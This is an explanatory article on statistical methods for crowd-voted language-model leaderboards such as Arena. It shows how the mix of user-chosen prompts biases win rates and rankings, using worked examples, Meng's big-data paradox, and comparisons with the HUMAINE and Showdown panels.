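# How evaluator-chosen prompts bias crowd rankings of language models

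## How votes on users' own questions become a ranking

Arena is a public website that ranks AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by popular vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. Arena fits a statistical model to millions of these votes and publishes the result as a leaderboard. In most other tests, every model answers the same fixed list of questions, and testers mark the answers against a key. These tests become less reliable over time because the questions can leak into the data used to train later models. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this as one reason for collecting new questions from the public.

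Because users choose the questions, the ranking depends on who takes part and what they ask, as well as on the models. If most users ask about code, the ranking mostly measures coding skill.

### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. The visitor types any question or instruction, and Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side without names. A visitor who cannot choose after one answer from each can keep talking to the same two models until they prefer one. Arena reveals the names after the vote. The visitor can then continue the same chat, but new models write the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). The 2024 version of the site also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad".

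Several rules keep brand loyalty out of the votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count toward the ranking, and votes from the separate mode in which visitors pick two models by name do not count. Arena also discards conversations in which a user tried to get a model to identify itself. These account for under 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

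There are no comparable rules for the prompts. Chiang and colleagues deliberately left the text box empty because they hoped for more variety and for questions that resemble real use. Each person may submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* notes that in a published set of 128,287 comparisons, hardly any prompt recurs from one pair of models to another. So two models on the leaderboard have mostly answered different questions, except when they were paired in a battle.

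### Growth, and who uses the ranking

Chatbot Arena began in spring 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It counted 4,700 valid votes in its first week. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per person. Chiang and colleagues reported over 1.5 million votes in a later talk. The project moved to its own site in September 2024, which LMSYS said would make it more independent (*Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). In April 2025 the project, by then called LMArena, announced that it was becoming a company. It took the name Arena on January 28, 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users.

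By late June 2026, Arena reported over 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes across its whole platform, which also compares models that make images, video and websites. The text leaderboard, the direct descendant of the original, was based on 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models on November 22, 2026, according to Arena (2026).

AI developers watch this ranking closely enough to test models on it before release. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a developer to enter several unreleased variants under code names and see the results privately. Arena had run more than 300 such tests by April 2025. It also sells detailed evaluations to AI labs and other companies. That business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*.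 For buyers, the leaderboard page lists each model's price next to its score.

### From votes to scores

Arena computes the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons. Each language model $m$ has a single score $s_m$, and the chance that $m$ beats $m'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+\exp(s_{m'}-s_m)}$$

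Equal scores give 50%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the absolute level is arbitrary.

The website converts these scores to a scale like the one for chess ratings. The code that bryanyzhu (2024) reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* uses base 10 instead of base $e$, multiplies by 400 and adds 1,000. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe the rescaling as purely cosmetic in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. On the public scale, a model rated $d$ points above another should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their battles, with a tie counting as half a win. The table applies this formula to scores from November 22, 2026.

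| Gap in points | Expected win rate of the higher model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) against Gemini 4 Argon (1,520) |
| 34 | 55% | First place (1,527) against fifteenth (1,493) |
| 100 | 64% | |
| 222 | 78% | Gemini 4 Carbon against Granite 4.1 8B (1,305), a small IBM model |
| 400 | 91% | |

The scores at the top of the leaderboard are therefore very close. A company that picks MiMo-V2.6-Pro (1,481) over Gemini 4 Carbon pays about 1 cent for a typical task instead of 5, and Arena's votes suggest people would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon's answer about 57% of the time. But that 57% is an average over questions Arena's visitors asked, and the company's own questions may be quite different.

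Arena uses maximum likelihood, which means it chooses the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If model A wins 64 of 100 battles against model B, the votes are most probable when A's chance of winning is 64%, which corresponds to a gap of 100 points. With hundreds of models, a computer adjusts all the scores together until no change improves the fit. If every vote has equal weight, each model's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number. The method also links models that were never paired, through chains of common opponents, which matters because the leaderboard still lists chatbots from early 2023.

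Giving each model a single score loses information. Suppose A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100. The formula then puts A 200 points ahead of C, which predicts a win rate of 76%. If the real rate is 65%, perhaps because C is good at the things A is bad at, no set of scores can match all three results, and the fitted scores are a compromise. A single score also can't show that a model is strong at programming and weak at fiction, although Arena publishes separate leaderboards for domains such as software, which accounts for about a third of the text votes (Arena, 2026).

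Until December 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. But most language models stay fixed after release, and Arena has the full record of battles. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) therefore announced a switch to Bradley-Terry, which gave steadier scores and better estimates of their uncertainty.

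### Equal weight for pairs, none for prompts

Arena does not show every pair of models equally often. In the period that Chiang and colleagues describe, it concentrated on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was least certain and each vote taught the most. Left alone, those pairs would dominate the fit. The remedy was to divide each vote's weight by the probability of drawing its pair:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s} \sum_{t} \frac{1}{P(A_t)}\,\ell(H_t, p_t)$$

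Here $A_t$ is the pair of models in battle $t$, $H_t$ is the vote (1 if the first model won, 0 if it lost), and $p_t$ is the first model's probability of winning, given the scores $s$. The loss $\ell(H,p) = -\left(H\log p + (1-H)\log(1-p)\right)$ is large when the scores imply a low probability for the actual vote, and minimizing its sum over battles maximizes the likelihood.

Take a pair that Arena draws in 2% of battles and another that it draws in 0.5%. Over 10,000 battles the first collects about 200 votes at a weight of 50 and the second about 50 votes at a weight of 200. Both end up with a total weight of 10,000. (A pair that never meets has no votes to weight, so the method can equalize only the pairs that Arena actually draws.)

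Arena revised the scheme in July 2025 but continued to give frequent matchups less weight. It promises on its policy page that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". That is reasonable as a claim about how often Arena picks each model, but it doesn't address which questions users ask.

The weight in the formula depends on the pair of models and on nothing else. In fact the prompt has no symbol anywhere in this part of the paper. The quantity that Chiang and colleagues set out to estimate for each pair is the expected vote given the pair, $\mathbb{E}[H_t \mid A_t = a]$, and this is already an average over prompts. Written out, with $q(x)$ for the share of prompts of kind $x$ and $\theta(a,x)$ for the win rate of pair $a$ on that kind, it becomes

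$$\theta(a) = \sum_x q(x)\,\theta(a,x)$$

Arena weights votes so that each pair of models counts equally, but the prompt mix, given by the shares $q(x)$, is whatever users supplied. If programming questions doubled as a share of traffic next month, their influence on the ranking would double too, without anyone at Arena deciding that it should.

Dividing by the probability of each kind of prompt would be harder than dividing by the probability of each pair. Arena's software sets the odds of drawing a pair, so the right weight is known exactly, and giving all pairs equal weight is a natural default. For prompts, Arena would have to sort the questions into kinds, estimate how common each kind is, and then decide how common it ought to be, since equal shares for poetry, tax law and Python would be a strange default.

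Arena assigns models to questions at random, so neither model in a pair gets systematically easier prompts. This makes the comparison fair for the mix of questions Arena's users ask, but a hospital or a law firm has a different mix. Whether that changes the ranking depends on how much the models' relative strengths vary from one kind of question to the next. A model that wins 60% of battles on every subject, for example, would win 60% under any mix.

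Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena, expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts from a chat website might misrepresent professional and specialized use. Before that warning, in December 2023, LMSYS had separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one. The March version scored 1201 and the June version that replaced it scored 1152, although many people would have expected the newer one to be at least as good. LMSYS listed a change in users' prompts or voting habits as one possible cause, since the two versions had mostly served at different times. It then brought the March version back, which still did well in its first 1,000 new votes. This is evidence against a change in prompts or voting habits as the cause, though 1,000 votes are too few to rule it out.

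In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats, a tenth of which it had been converting into battles. It reported that these votes skew toward longer and harder prompts, coding and instruction following. Arena added corrections to the fit for a tendency to favor the answer on the left and for an advantage to models from the same company as the one used earlier in the chat. It announced no correction for the shift in prompts.

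Another adjustment, "style control", adds the length and formatting of the two answers to the regression, so that a model gains less from long or heavily formatted replies. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that it moved several models noticeably in the ranking. Style control adjusts for features of the answers and leaves the mix of questions unchanged.

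### What the confidence intervals cover

Each Arena score comes with a 95% confidence interval. In the sample output for LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124, with an interval from 1118 to 1131. Since November 2025, Arena has also used the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. In the same sample, an earlier preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro has an interval from 1082 to 1114, so it could rank anywhere from second to sixth among the ten models shown.

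The bootstrap, the older way of computing these intervals, makes their meaning easy to see. The computer draws battles at random from the record, with replacement, until it has a new dataset of the original size. It refits the scores, repeats this many times, and measures how much the scores vary. Every artificial dataset comes from the same pool of prompts, so its mix of questions differs from the original only by chance. The spread of scores therefore reflects chance in which of Arena's users voted, on which of their questions, and with which pair of models.

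In July 2025 Arena replaced the bootstrap with a formula that gives nearly identical intervals with far less computation. The formula belongs to a family of methods that remain valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, which is a strength because no single score per model describes the votes perfectly. A valid interval will usually contain the best-fitting score for the population that produced the votes, and that population includes its prompt mix. Chiang and colleagues checked their intervals on artificial votes generated from known scores, and the intervals contained the true scores about as often as they should. The artificial votes had no prompts, so the check could not have detected a problem with the prompts.

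Collecting four times as many votes roughly halves the width of a score's confidence interval, but it does not reduce the difference between a model's score on Arena's questions and its score on a hospital's questions. Arena allows for a similar effect when it lists a model that it tested before release. It marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, because the score may shift as the public's prompts and votes change after the launch.

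## What a crowd ranking measures, and when the prompt mix distorts it

A win rate on Arena is an average over the prompts that users supplied, and a reader with another use in mind may need a different average. To compare the two, take a pair of models, A and B. As before, $q(x)$ is the share of prompts of kind $x$, or domain $x$, among those that received votes. Write $\theta(x)$ for A's win rate over B in that domain, and $q^*(x)$ for the domain's share in the reader's intended use, the target mix. The two averages are:

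$$\theta_{\text{votes}} = \sum_x q(x)\,\theta(x) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{target}} = \sum_x q^*(x)\,\theta(x)$$

The votes estimate $\theta_{\text{votes}}$, but the reader wants $\theta_{\text{target}}$. The difference is the bias:

$$\text{bias} = \theta_{\text{votes}} - \theta_{\text{target}} = \sum_x \big(q(x) - q^*(x)\big)\,\theta(x)$$

"Bias" here means an error that remains no matter how many votes people cast. It doesn't imply that anyone voted carelessly or rigged the result.

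The same idea works without domains. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* gives each prompt its own win rate and averages these rates over any collection of prompts, such as a person's or a company's chat history. Somebody then has to supply the target mix.

### A worked example

In a fictional example, the votes are 40% coding, 35% information (requests for facts and explanations) and 25% writing, while everyday chatbot use is 10% coding, 60% information and 30% writing.

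| Domain | A's win rate over B | Observed share | Target share | Difference in share × win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 62% | 40% | 10% | +18.6 points |
| Information | 46% | 35% | 60% | −11.5 points |
| Writing | 44% | 25% | 30% | −2.2 points |
| **A's average win rate, and the bias** | | **51.9%** | **47.0%** | **+4.9 points** |

With the observed shares, A wins 0.40 × 62% + 0.35 × 46% + 0.25 × 44% = 51.9% of battles, which puts it about 13 points ahead on Arena's rating scale. With the target shares, A wins 47.0% and trails by about 21 points, so the models swap places even though no one's judgment of any answer has changed.

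That is a swing of 34 rating points, the same as the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in late November 2026. The table's numbers are fictional, so they aren't evidence that real errors are this large, but none of them is extreme.

The last column is a poor guide to where the bias comes from. Its −11.5 for information is large mainly because that domain's share differs by 25 percentage points. Because the differences in share add up to zero, subtracting the same number from every win rate leaves the total unchanged. If we subtract 47 percentage points, A's average under the target mix, coding contributes 0.30 × 15 = 4.5 points, information 0.25 and writing 0.15. Nearly all of the bias comes from an excess of coding prompts, on which A is unusually strong.

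The largest possible bias is also quick to calculate. Turning the observed mix into the target mix would move 30% of the prompts from coding to the other domains. A's win rates in its best and worst domains differ by 18 percentage points, so the move can change A's average win rate by at most 0.30 × 18 = 5.4 points. If A had won 64% of the votes, a lead of 100 rating points, it would still be ahead of B under the target mix.

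The formula assumes that A's win rate within a domain is the same for both sets of prompts. That may be wrong. Arena's coding prompts might be mostly small games and puzzles, for example, while everyday coding prompts are mostly about spreadsheets. The full error has a second part:

$$\sum_x q^*(x)\,\big(\theta_{\text{votes}}(x) - \theta_{\text{target}}(x)\big)$$

If A won 62% of Arena's coding battles but would win only 52% on everyday coding prompts, the 10-point gap would add 0.10 × 10 = 1 percentage point to the error. Splitting prompts into finer domains reduces the problem but leaves fewer votes in each.

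### Why more votes do not help

Suppose A and B have met 10,000 times on the observed mix and A has won 51.9%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.519 \times 0.481 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 50.9% to 52.9%. The target value of 47.0% is far outside it. Other numbers of votes give these intervals:

| Votes | 95% interval for A's win rate | Includes the target value of 47.0%? |
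|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.1% to 61.7% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 48.8% to 55.0% | No |
| 10,000 | 50.9% to 52.9% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 51.8% to 52.0% | No |

A careful reader would conclude from 100 votes that the models are too close to call, but after a million votes would be sure that A is better, even though A is not better for everyday use.

About 100 votes on prompts drawn at random from the target mix would have a typical error of 4.9 percentage points, the same as the bias in the 10,000 votes. For a question about everyday use, the effective sample size of the 10,000 votes is therefore about 100, and collecting 10 million votes would not increase it.

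New votes correct some other biases. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 critique, objected that developers could test many unreleased variants on Arena and publish only the best. The highest-scoring of 50 variants was probably a little lucky, so its score is too high. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. That is right for luck, because the new votes are independent of the old ones. But new votes don't correct a surplus of coding prompts, because the new voters bring the same surplus.

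### Meng's identity

Statisticians know this problem from large opinion surveys. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, which holds whether or not the sample is random.

Imagine a population of $N$ prompts. Each has a value $G$, equal to 1 if A would win on it and 0 if B would. Let $R$ be 1 for the $n$ prompts that end up in the data and 0 for the rest, and let $f = n/N$ be the fraction recorded. The sample average is the population average of $R \times G$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the population average of $G$ leaves the covariance of $R$ and $G$, divided by $f$. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so

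$$\overline{G}_n - \overline{G}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma_G$$

Here $\overline{G}_n$ is the average in the data, $\overline{G}_N$ is the average in the population, and $\sigma_G$ measures how much the outcomes vary. The correlation between the outcome and being in the data is $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any dataset in which the recorded values are accurate.

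Random sampling works because it typically keeps $\rho$ to around $1/\sqrt{N}$. This cancels the effect of population size, so a random poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. When people select themselves, $\rho$ can be larger.

Meng's main illustration is the 2016 US presidential election. By a rough guess, all the polls in the final weeks together covered 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Meng used a large online survey to estimate $\rho$ for reporting a vote for Donald Trump, and got about −0.005. Even a $\rho$ this small can cause a large error. In a tied electorate, it would arise if 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else answered the polls. The combined polls would then put Trump at 47.5%. They would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400, with a margin of error near 5 percentage points instead of the 0.06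 expected from a random sample of 2.3 million. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people surer of a wrong answer.

When the sample is small, the confidence interval is wide enough that it can contain the true value despite a modest bias. Meng calculates that a nominal 95% interval contains the true value about half the time when the bias is twice the standard error, and almost never when it is five times the standard error. In the example with A and B, the bias reaches two standard errors at about 400 votes and five at about 2,600. Arena's text leaderboard, with 9.2 million votes and 427 models, averages about 43,000 battles per model.

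The paradox also appears in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of first doses in India in 2021 with a benchmark from the country's vaccination portal. The larger survey typically had 25,000 responses and the smaller one 2,700. Both overstated vaccination, but the error averaged 37% in the larger survey, even after weighting, and 14% in the smaller one.

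*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) points out that a sample of 99% of the population will be nearly right even if the selection is somewhat biased. But a leaderboard records far fewer than 99% of the prompts that people send to chatbots.

One part of Meng's argument fits leaderboards less well. His "Law of Large Populations" holds that, for a fixed $\rho$, the error measured in standard errors of a random sample grows with $\sqrt{N}$. The statistician Roderick Little objected in 2023, and Ricottone summarizes the objection in *The "Law of Large Populations" Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*. Little writes the bias as $(1-f)$ times the difference between the recorded and unrecorded averages. Population size then affects the bias only through $f$, and $\rho$ has to change with population size if all else stays equal.

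The example supports Little's objection. If the target population is a billion prompts, of which 10,000 receive votes, a bias of 4.9 percentage points corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.0003. If the population is a trillion prompts with the same mix, $\rho$ falls to about 0.00001, but the bias is still 4.9 points. So the number of prompts in the world barely affects a leaderboard. The bias depends on how the prompts with votes differ from the rest, and the formula with domains measures that difference directly. The paradox still holds despite Little's objection, because a million votes on an unrepresentative mix of prompts still give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

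### Three premises

The argument that a leaderboard is biased for a particular use needs three premises:

1. The prompts that received votes have a different mix from the target.
2. The models' relative strengths differ from one domain to another.
3. The resulting errors do not cancel in the sum.

The sum can differ from zero only if the mixes and the relative strengths both differ, so the premise about cancellation implies the others. Separating them is still useful because different evidence bears on each.

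Arena's mix of prompts might match the reader's own. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that software and AI topics made up about 30% of the prompts in a set of Arena votes from 2025. That share is surely too high for a hospital and may be too low for a software company. But some readers' own use looks much like Arena's, and the argument that the prompt mix distorts the ranking doesn't apply to them. The mixes only have to match on features that affect which model wins. For example, if Arena's users asked more of their questions at night, that would matter only if the night-time questions were different.

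If the models' relative strengths are the same in every domain, the prompt mix doesn't affect the ranking. Relative strengths can be the same even when some domains are much harder than others. If two models are equally bad at tax law, they split the tax law battles evenly, just as they would if both were equally good.

This premise is clearly false for some pairs of models and true for others. In a small test by Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS, with another AI model as the judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python and on 53% of prompts about movies. The differences are usually milder across many models. Jung and colleagues found that rankings in single domains correlated with the overall ranking at 0.60 to over 0.93.

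The $x$ in the bias formula can stand for a language as well as a topic, so a reader who checks only topics could conclude too early that the prompt mix is harmless. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) found that separate rankings for each task fit the votes about as poorly as the overall ranking, while separate rankings for each language fit them much better. Some of that advantage may be overfitting, since the analysis covered 52 models and accepted groups with as few as 50 votes.

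Finally, the errors might cancel. With the same shares as in the example, if A wins 50% on coding, 48% on information and 60% on writing, its average is 51.8% under both the observed and target mixes. The bias is zero even though the mixes are as far apart as before and A's win rates vary by 12 percentage points.

Exact cancellation like this would be a coincidence, and on a leaderboard with hundreds of models it would have to recur for many pairs. Approximate cancellation is much more plausible. If Arena has too many prompts in some domains and too few in others, with no relation to which model is better at them, the errors will mostly offset each other. A large bias requires one model to be strong in the overrepresented domains. This is plausible, because a company that trains its model heavily on programming gains most on programmers' prompts.

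### The objection that there is no bias

A defender of Arena can accept this arithmetic and still deny that the leaderboard is biased. If the target is "what Arena users ask", then $q^*(x) = q(x)$ in every domain, every term in the formula is zero, and the confidence intervals can be read as reported.

Every average win rate depends on a mix of prompts, so there is no neutral ranking from which Arena's could deviate. Anyone who calls the leaderboard biased has to say which mix it should reflect and defend that choice, because the formula doesn't determine the right mix. Meng similarly argues that a dataset can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

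Arena's votes are an excellent record of which answers its visitors prefer on their own questions. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators replied to *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rankings "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences". That is true, and a reader who takes the rankings to mean only that is not misled about the prompts.

The objection that the bias is zero by definition holds only if the target is the set of prompts that received votes, with each vote counted once. Arena's users also ask questions on which they never vote, and they may be more willing to vote on some kinds than on others. Someone who votes 500 times counts 500 times, so the average over votes differs from an average over people. Most readers open a leaderboard to learn which model will be better for them, or better in general, rather than which did better on the prompts that received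 votes.

Arena's own descriptions encourage the broader reading. Arena calls the leaderboard "grounded in real-world use" and says its mission is to measure AI for such use. In an earlier introduction, LMArena said the anonymous battles and varied prompts were designed to reduce bias and reflect diverse real-world uses. Arena goes further in its FAQ, telling users that the more they vote, "the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes".

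More votes make the leaderboard more "reliable" because they narrow the intervals, but they make it more "representative" only if they bring the mix of prompts closer to the use in question. A nurse who starts asking clinical questions could make it more representative of chatbot use in general, while another thousand Python questions from the same programmers could make it less so.

In the founding paper's limitations section, Chiang and colleagues warn that the prompts might misrepresent professional use. In the introduction, however, they describe the same prompts as "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications", based on an analysis that found a wide variety of topics. But prompts can cover hundreds of topics without matching each topic's share of real use. In the worked example, the prompts contain four times as much coding as everyday use does.

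The limitations section is more careful and acknowledges that professional users have a different mix of prompts. That difference alone doesn't establish that the ranking is wrong for them, because any error also depends on the models' relative strengths and on whether the effects of the different prompts cancel out.

An arena can also make more modest claims about its results. Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, opened to the public in October 2024. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of human preference, and not directly of factual accuracy or technical ability. This description doesn't address how preferences can depend on the mix of prompts, but a leaderboard could state that mix just as plainly.

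Instead of using the overall average, readers with a narrower use in mind can filter Arena's leaderboard by occupation or to prompts from expert contributors, as an Arena help page explains. The default setting is "Overall".

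## Who votes and what they ask

Arena's users choose whether to visit the site, what to ask there, and whether to vote on the answers. Each choice is a form of self-selection that can by itself make the prompts behind the leaderboard differ from a reader's own.

### From ordinary use to a vote

Programmers are probably more likely than most people to visit a site that compares AI models. They may test the models with puzzles that never come up in their work. A visitor who wanted help with a cover letter may copy the better answer and leave without voting.

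To see how these choices combine, divide the visitors into groups, such as programmers and everyone else. Let $c(g)$ be the share of the site's prompts that come from group $g$, $a(x \mid g)$ the share of that group's prompts in domain $x$, and $r(x,g)$ the fraction of those prompts that receive a vote. The observed prompt mix is then

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{\bar r}\sum_g c(g)\,a(x \mid g)\,r(x,g)$$

where $\bar r$ is the fraction of all prompts that receive a vote. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to 100%.

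The table below uses invented numbers to show how coding could rise from 10% of everyday prompts to 40% of votes, as in the earlier example of models A and B. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Stage | What happens | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Programmers send 10% of prompts. Coding is 55% of their prompts and 5% of other people's. | 10% |
| Visiting | Programmers send 40% of the prompts on the site. | 25% |
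| Asking | On the site, coding rises to 60% of programmers' prompts and 10% of other people's. | 30% |
| Voting | Visitors vote on 28% of coding prompts and 18% of the rest. | 40% |

Nobody could infer these causes from the 40% alone, because coding would also reach 40% if programmers sent 70% of the site's prompts, everyone asked what they ask in everyday life, and all prompts were equally likely to get a vote.

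How to correct the mix depends on its cause. With the table's numbers, if Arena recruited new visitors until programmers sent 10% of the prompts, as in everyday use, coding would still make up 22% of the votes. The choices can also offset each other. Checking code takes time, so visitors might vote on it less often than on poems, which would bring coding's share back down.

Arena's published votes show only the combined result. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS reported over a million visitors by March 2024 and about 90,000 voters by that January, which suggests that roughly nine in ten visitors never voted, at least partly because the site also let people chat with a single model. Their prompts could be much like the voters' prompts or quite different.

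Arena's visitors also decide whether to vote, and they do so after seeing the answers. Someone who sees no difference between them may leave instead of pressing "tie", so whether they vote can depend on the models as well as the topic.

### What Arena's voters ask

To check how varied the early prompts were, LMSYS used software to sort them by meaning into 600 clusters. The largest held only about 1% of the prompts. Wordplay made up 0.7%, for example, and travel itineraries 0.4%.

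But small clusters can add up to a large domain. Games in Python, basic Python, C++ threads and database queries were separate clusters, each with 0.2% or 0.3% of the prompts. At an average size of about 0.17%, 180 programming clusters would make up 30% of the data, even though the list of clusters would look just as varied.

Jung and colleagues sorted prompts by topic in a later set of 135,634 votes on 53 models, which Arena collected between April and July 2025. An AI model first wrote a short English description of each prompt's topic, so that prompts with the same purpose would be grouped together even if their wording differed. Software then grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters. A stronger model proposed broader categories, and the researchers corrected these by hand, moving 13% of the clusters. Software development and AI made up about 30% of the prompts. About 6% were math according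 to the dataset's own labels, which can overlap with those topics.

Jung and colleagues take the 30% as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. That is plausible, but votes don't record voters' occupations. A teacher who asks two models for a small web game also adds to the software share. LMSYS expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, but that was also a guess, and no user survey accompanied it.

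An older comparison suggests that the technical slant arises before anyone votes. In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) drew 1,000 queries from each of several collections and placed them on a map where similar queries lie close together. The two collections from Arena's website had a higher proportion of technical queries than either ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, or questions gathered from web pages.

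One of the Arena collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains conversations without votes. If ShareGPT fairly represents ordinary use, at least part of the slant must come from who chooses to visit or what they choose to ask.

ShareGPT is an imperfect stand-in for real use, because people share the conversations they find impressive or funny. Questions on web pages are often meant for other people rather than a chatbot. Ni and colleagues accept that one or both may differ from real use, and their map shows the direction of the difference but not its size. They suggest that audience size matters. ChatGPT had about 100 million users at the time, while the two Arena collections came from about 130,000 and 210,000 users. A small early audience probably did contain more enthusiasts, but a handful of datasets can't separate the effect of audience size from other differences between the sites.

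### What a recruited panel asks

An empty text box doesn't always attract questions about code. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, describe HUMAINE, a project in which 23,404 paid participants in the US and UK, recruited by demographic quotas, compared pairs of models. The participants could talk about anything they liked. An AI classifier later sorted the conversations by type of task and by domain:

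| Type of task | Share | Domain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 71.5% | Health and medicine | 12.9% |
| Personal advice | 10.5% | Sports | 8.8% |
| Project planning | 2.7% | Technology | 8.1% |
| Technical assistance | 2.4% | Cooking and food | 7.6% |
| Decision support | 2.2% | Creative arts | 7.5% |

The 2.4% for technical assistance excludes coding and debugging, which the classifier labeled as a separate type. The five types in the table add up to 89.3%, which leaves 10.7% for the other twelve. Even if all the remaining conversations were about code, coding and technical assistance together would come to 13.1%, less than half of the software and AI share on Arena.

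Rating the models was part of the paid task, so HUMAINE mostly removes the choice of whether to vote. The quotas reduce the effect of who takes part, but people still choose to join a panel of paid research participants, and two people of the same age, ethnicity and politics can use chatbots very differently. That leaves mainly the choice of what to ask.

That choice is itself unusual, because people normally open a chatbot when they need something. A participant with fifteen minutes to fill has to think of a topic, and a question about back pain or last night's match comes to mind more easily than one about a broken spreadsheet. The panel also asked for little writing. Writing help, creative writing and content creation all fall within the same 10.7% as coding, although writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT.

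People were equally free to choose their prompts on Arena and in HUMAINE, but the resulting mixes were very different. The two groups differed in who took part and why, and the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. It does show that free choice alone doesn't make a prompt mix representative.

### Professions on Showdown

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, runs a leaderboard called Showdown that comes closer to ordinary use than Arena or HUMAINE. Scale gives its contributors free access to many models in a chat app, which they use for their own work and personal questions. The app sometimes offers a comparison between the model in use and a rival. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), contributors aren't paid for taking part, and a Scale product manager called the free access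 a perk.

According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users can skip a comparison only before either answer appears. The quality of the answers therefore can't affect their decision, but the topic still can, since they have already typed the prompt and may be in a hurry or want to keep the matter private.

Showdown's users are also unrepresentative of the public. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Heavy voters have little influence, because people with fewer than 20 battles each supplied 95% of the total.

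Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analyzed 583,043 ordinary prompts from the app and 108,176 prompts from battles. They took each user's latest job title from a résumé and sorted the titles into 12 professions. Problem solving was the most common use overall, followed by knowledge questions, then writing and brainstorming. Problem solving made up 71% of software engineers' prompts. Lawyers and policy professionals used the models more for writing (32%) than for knowledge (29%).

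People in different professions also ask different questions about the same subject. Healthcare professionals sent 11% of all health questions, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. Scale classified 61% of healthcare professionals' medical questions as highly difficult.

Selecting only health prompts would therefore not be enough for a hospital. On Showdown, 89% of health prompts come from people outside the profession, who ask more than professionals do about exercise, skin conditions and their own aches. If one model is better at explaining symptoms and another at surgical planning, a ranking on health prompts would still favor the wrong model for the hospital. This is the second part of the error described earlier.

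Gu and colleagues also tested whether professions prefer different models. They fitted the votes with and without information about profession and measured how much this information improved the fit. Extra parameters always improve a fit a little by picking up chance patterns, so even if profession made no difference, the test statistic would average 209, the number of extra parameters, and would rarely exceed 250. It was 393, or 305 when the researchers also accounted for the prompt's topic.

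Adding topic to the model removed about half of the excess over 209. This suggests that professions vote differently partly because they ask about different topics. The other half could reflect real differences in taste, or differences between prompts that broad topics miss, such as those between a surgeon's questions and a jogger's. The test doesn't measure the size of the effect, and with 108,000 battles even small differences can be statistically significant.

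Gu and colleagues give one example, from 32,535 battles about coding, in which four entries from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family scored markedly higher with software engineers than with other users. Even a ranking limited to coding prompts could therefore mislead a company choosing a model for its programmers, if most of the voters were not software engineers.

Gu and colleagues also had the data to test whether prompts that lead to a battle differ from ordinary ones, but they published no comparison of the two topic mixes. They used the ordinary prompts to study usage and the battles to study preferences, and the two sets cover different periods. Showdown's published results therefore don't yet show how much the choice to vote changes the mix of topics, although Scale could work it out from its records.

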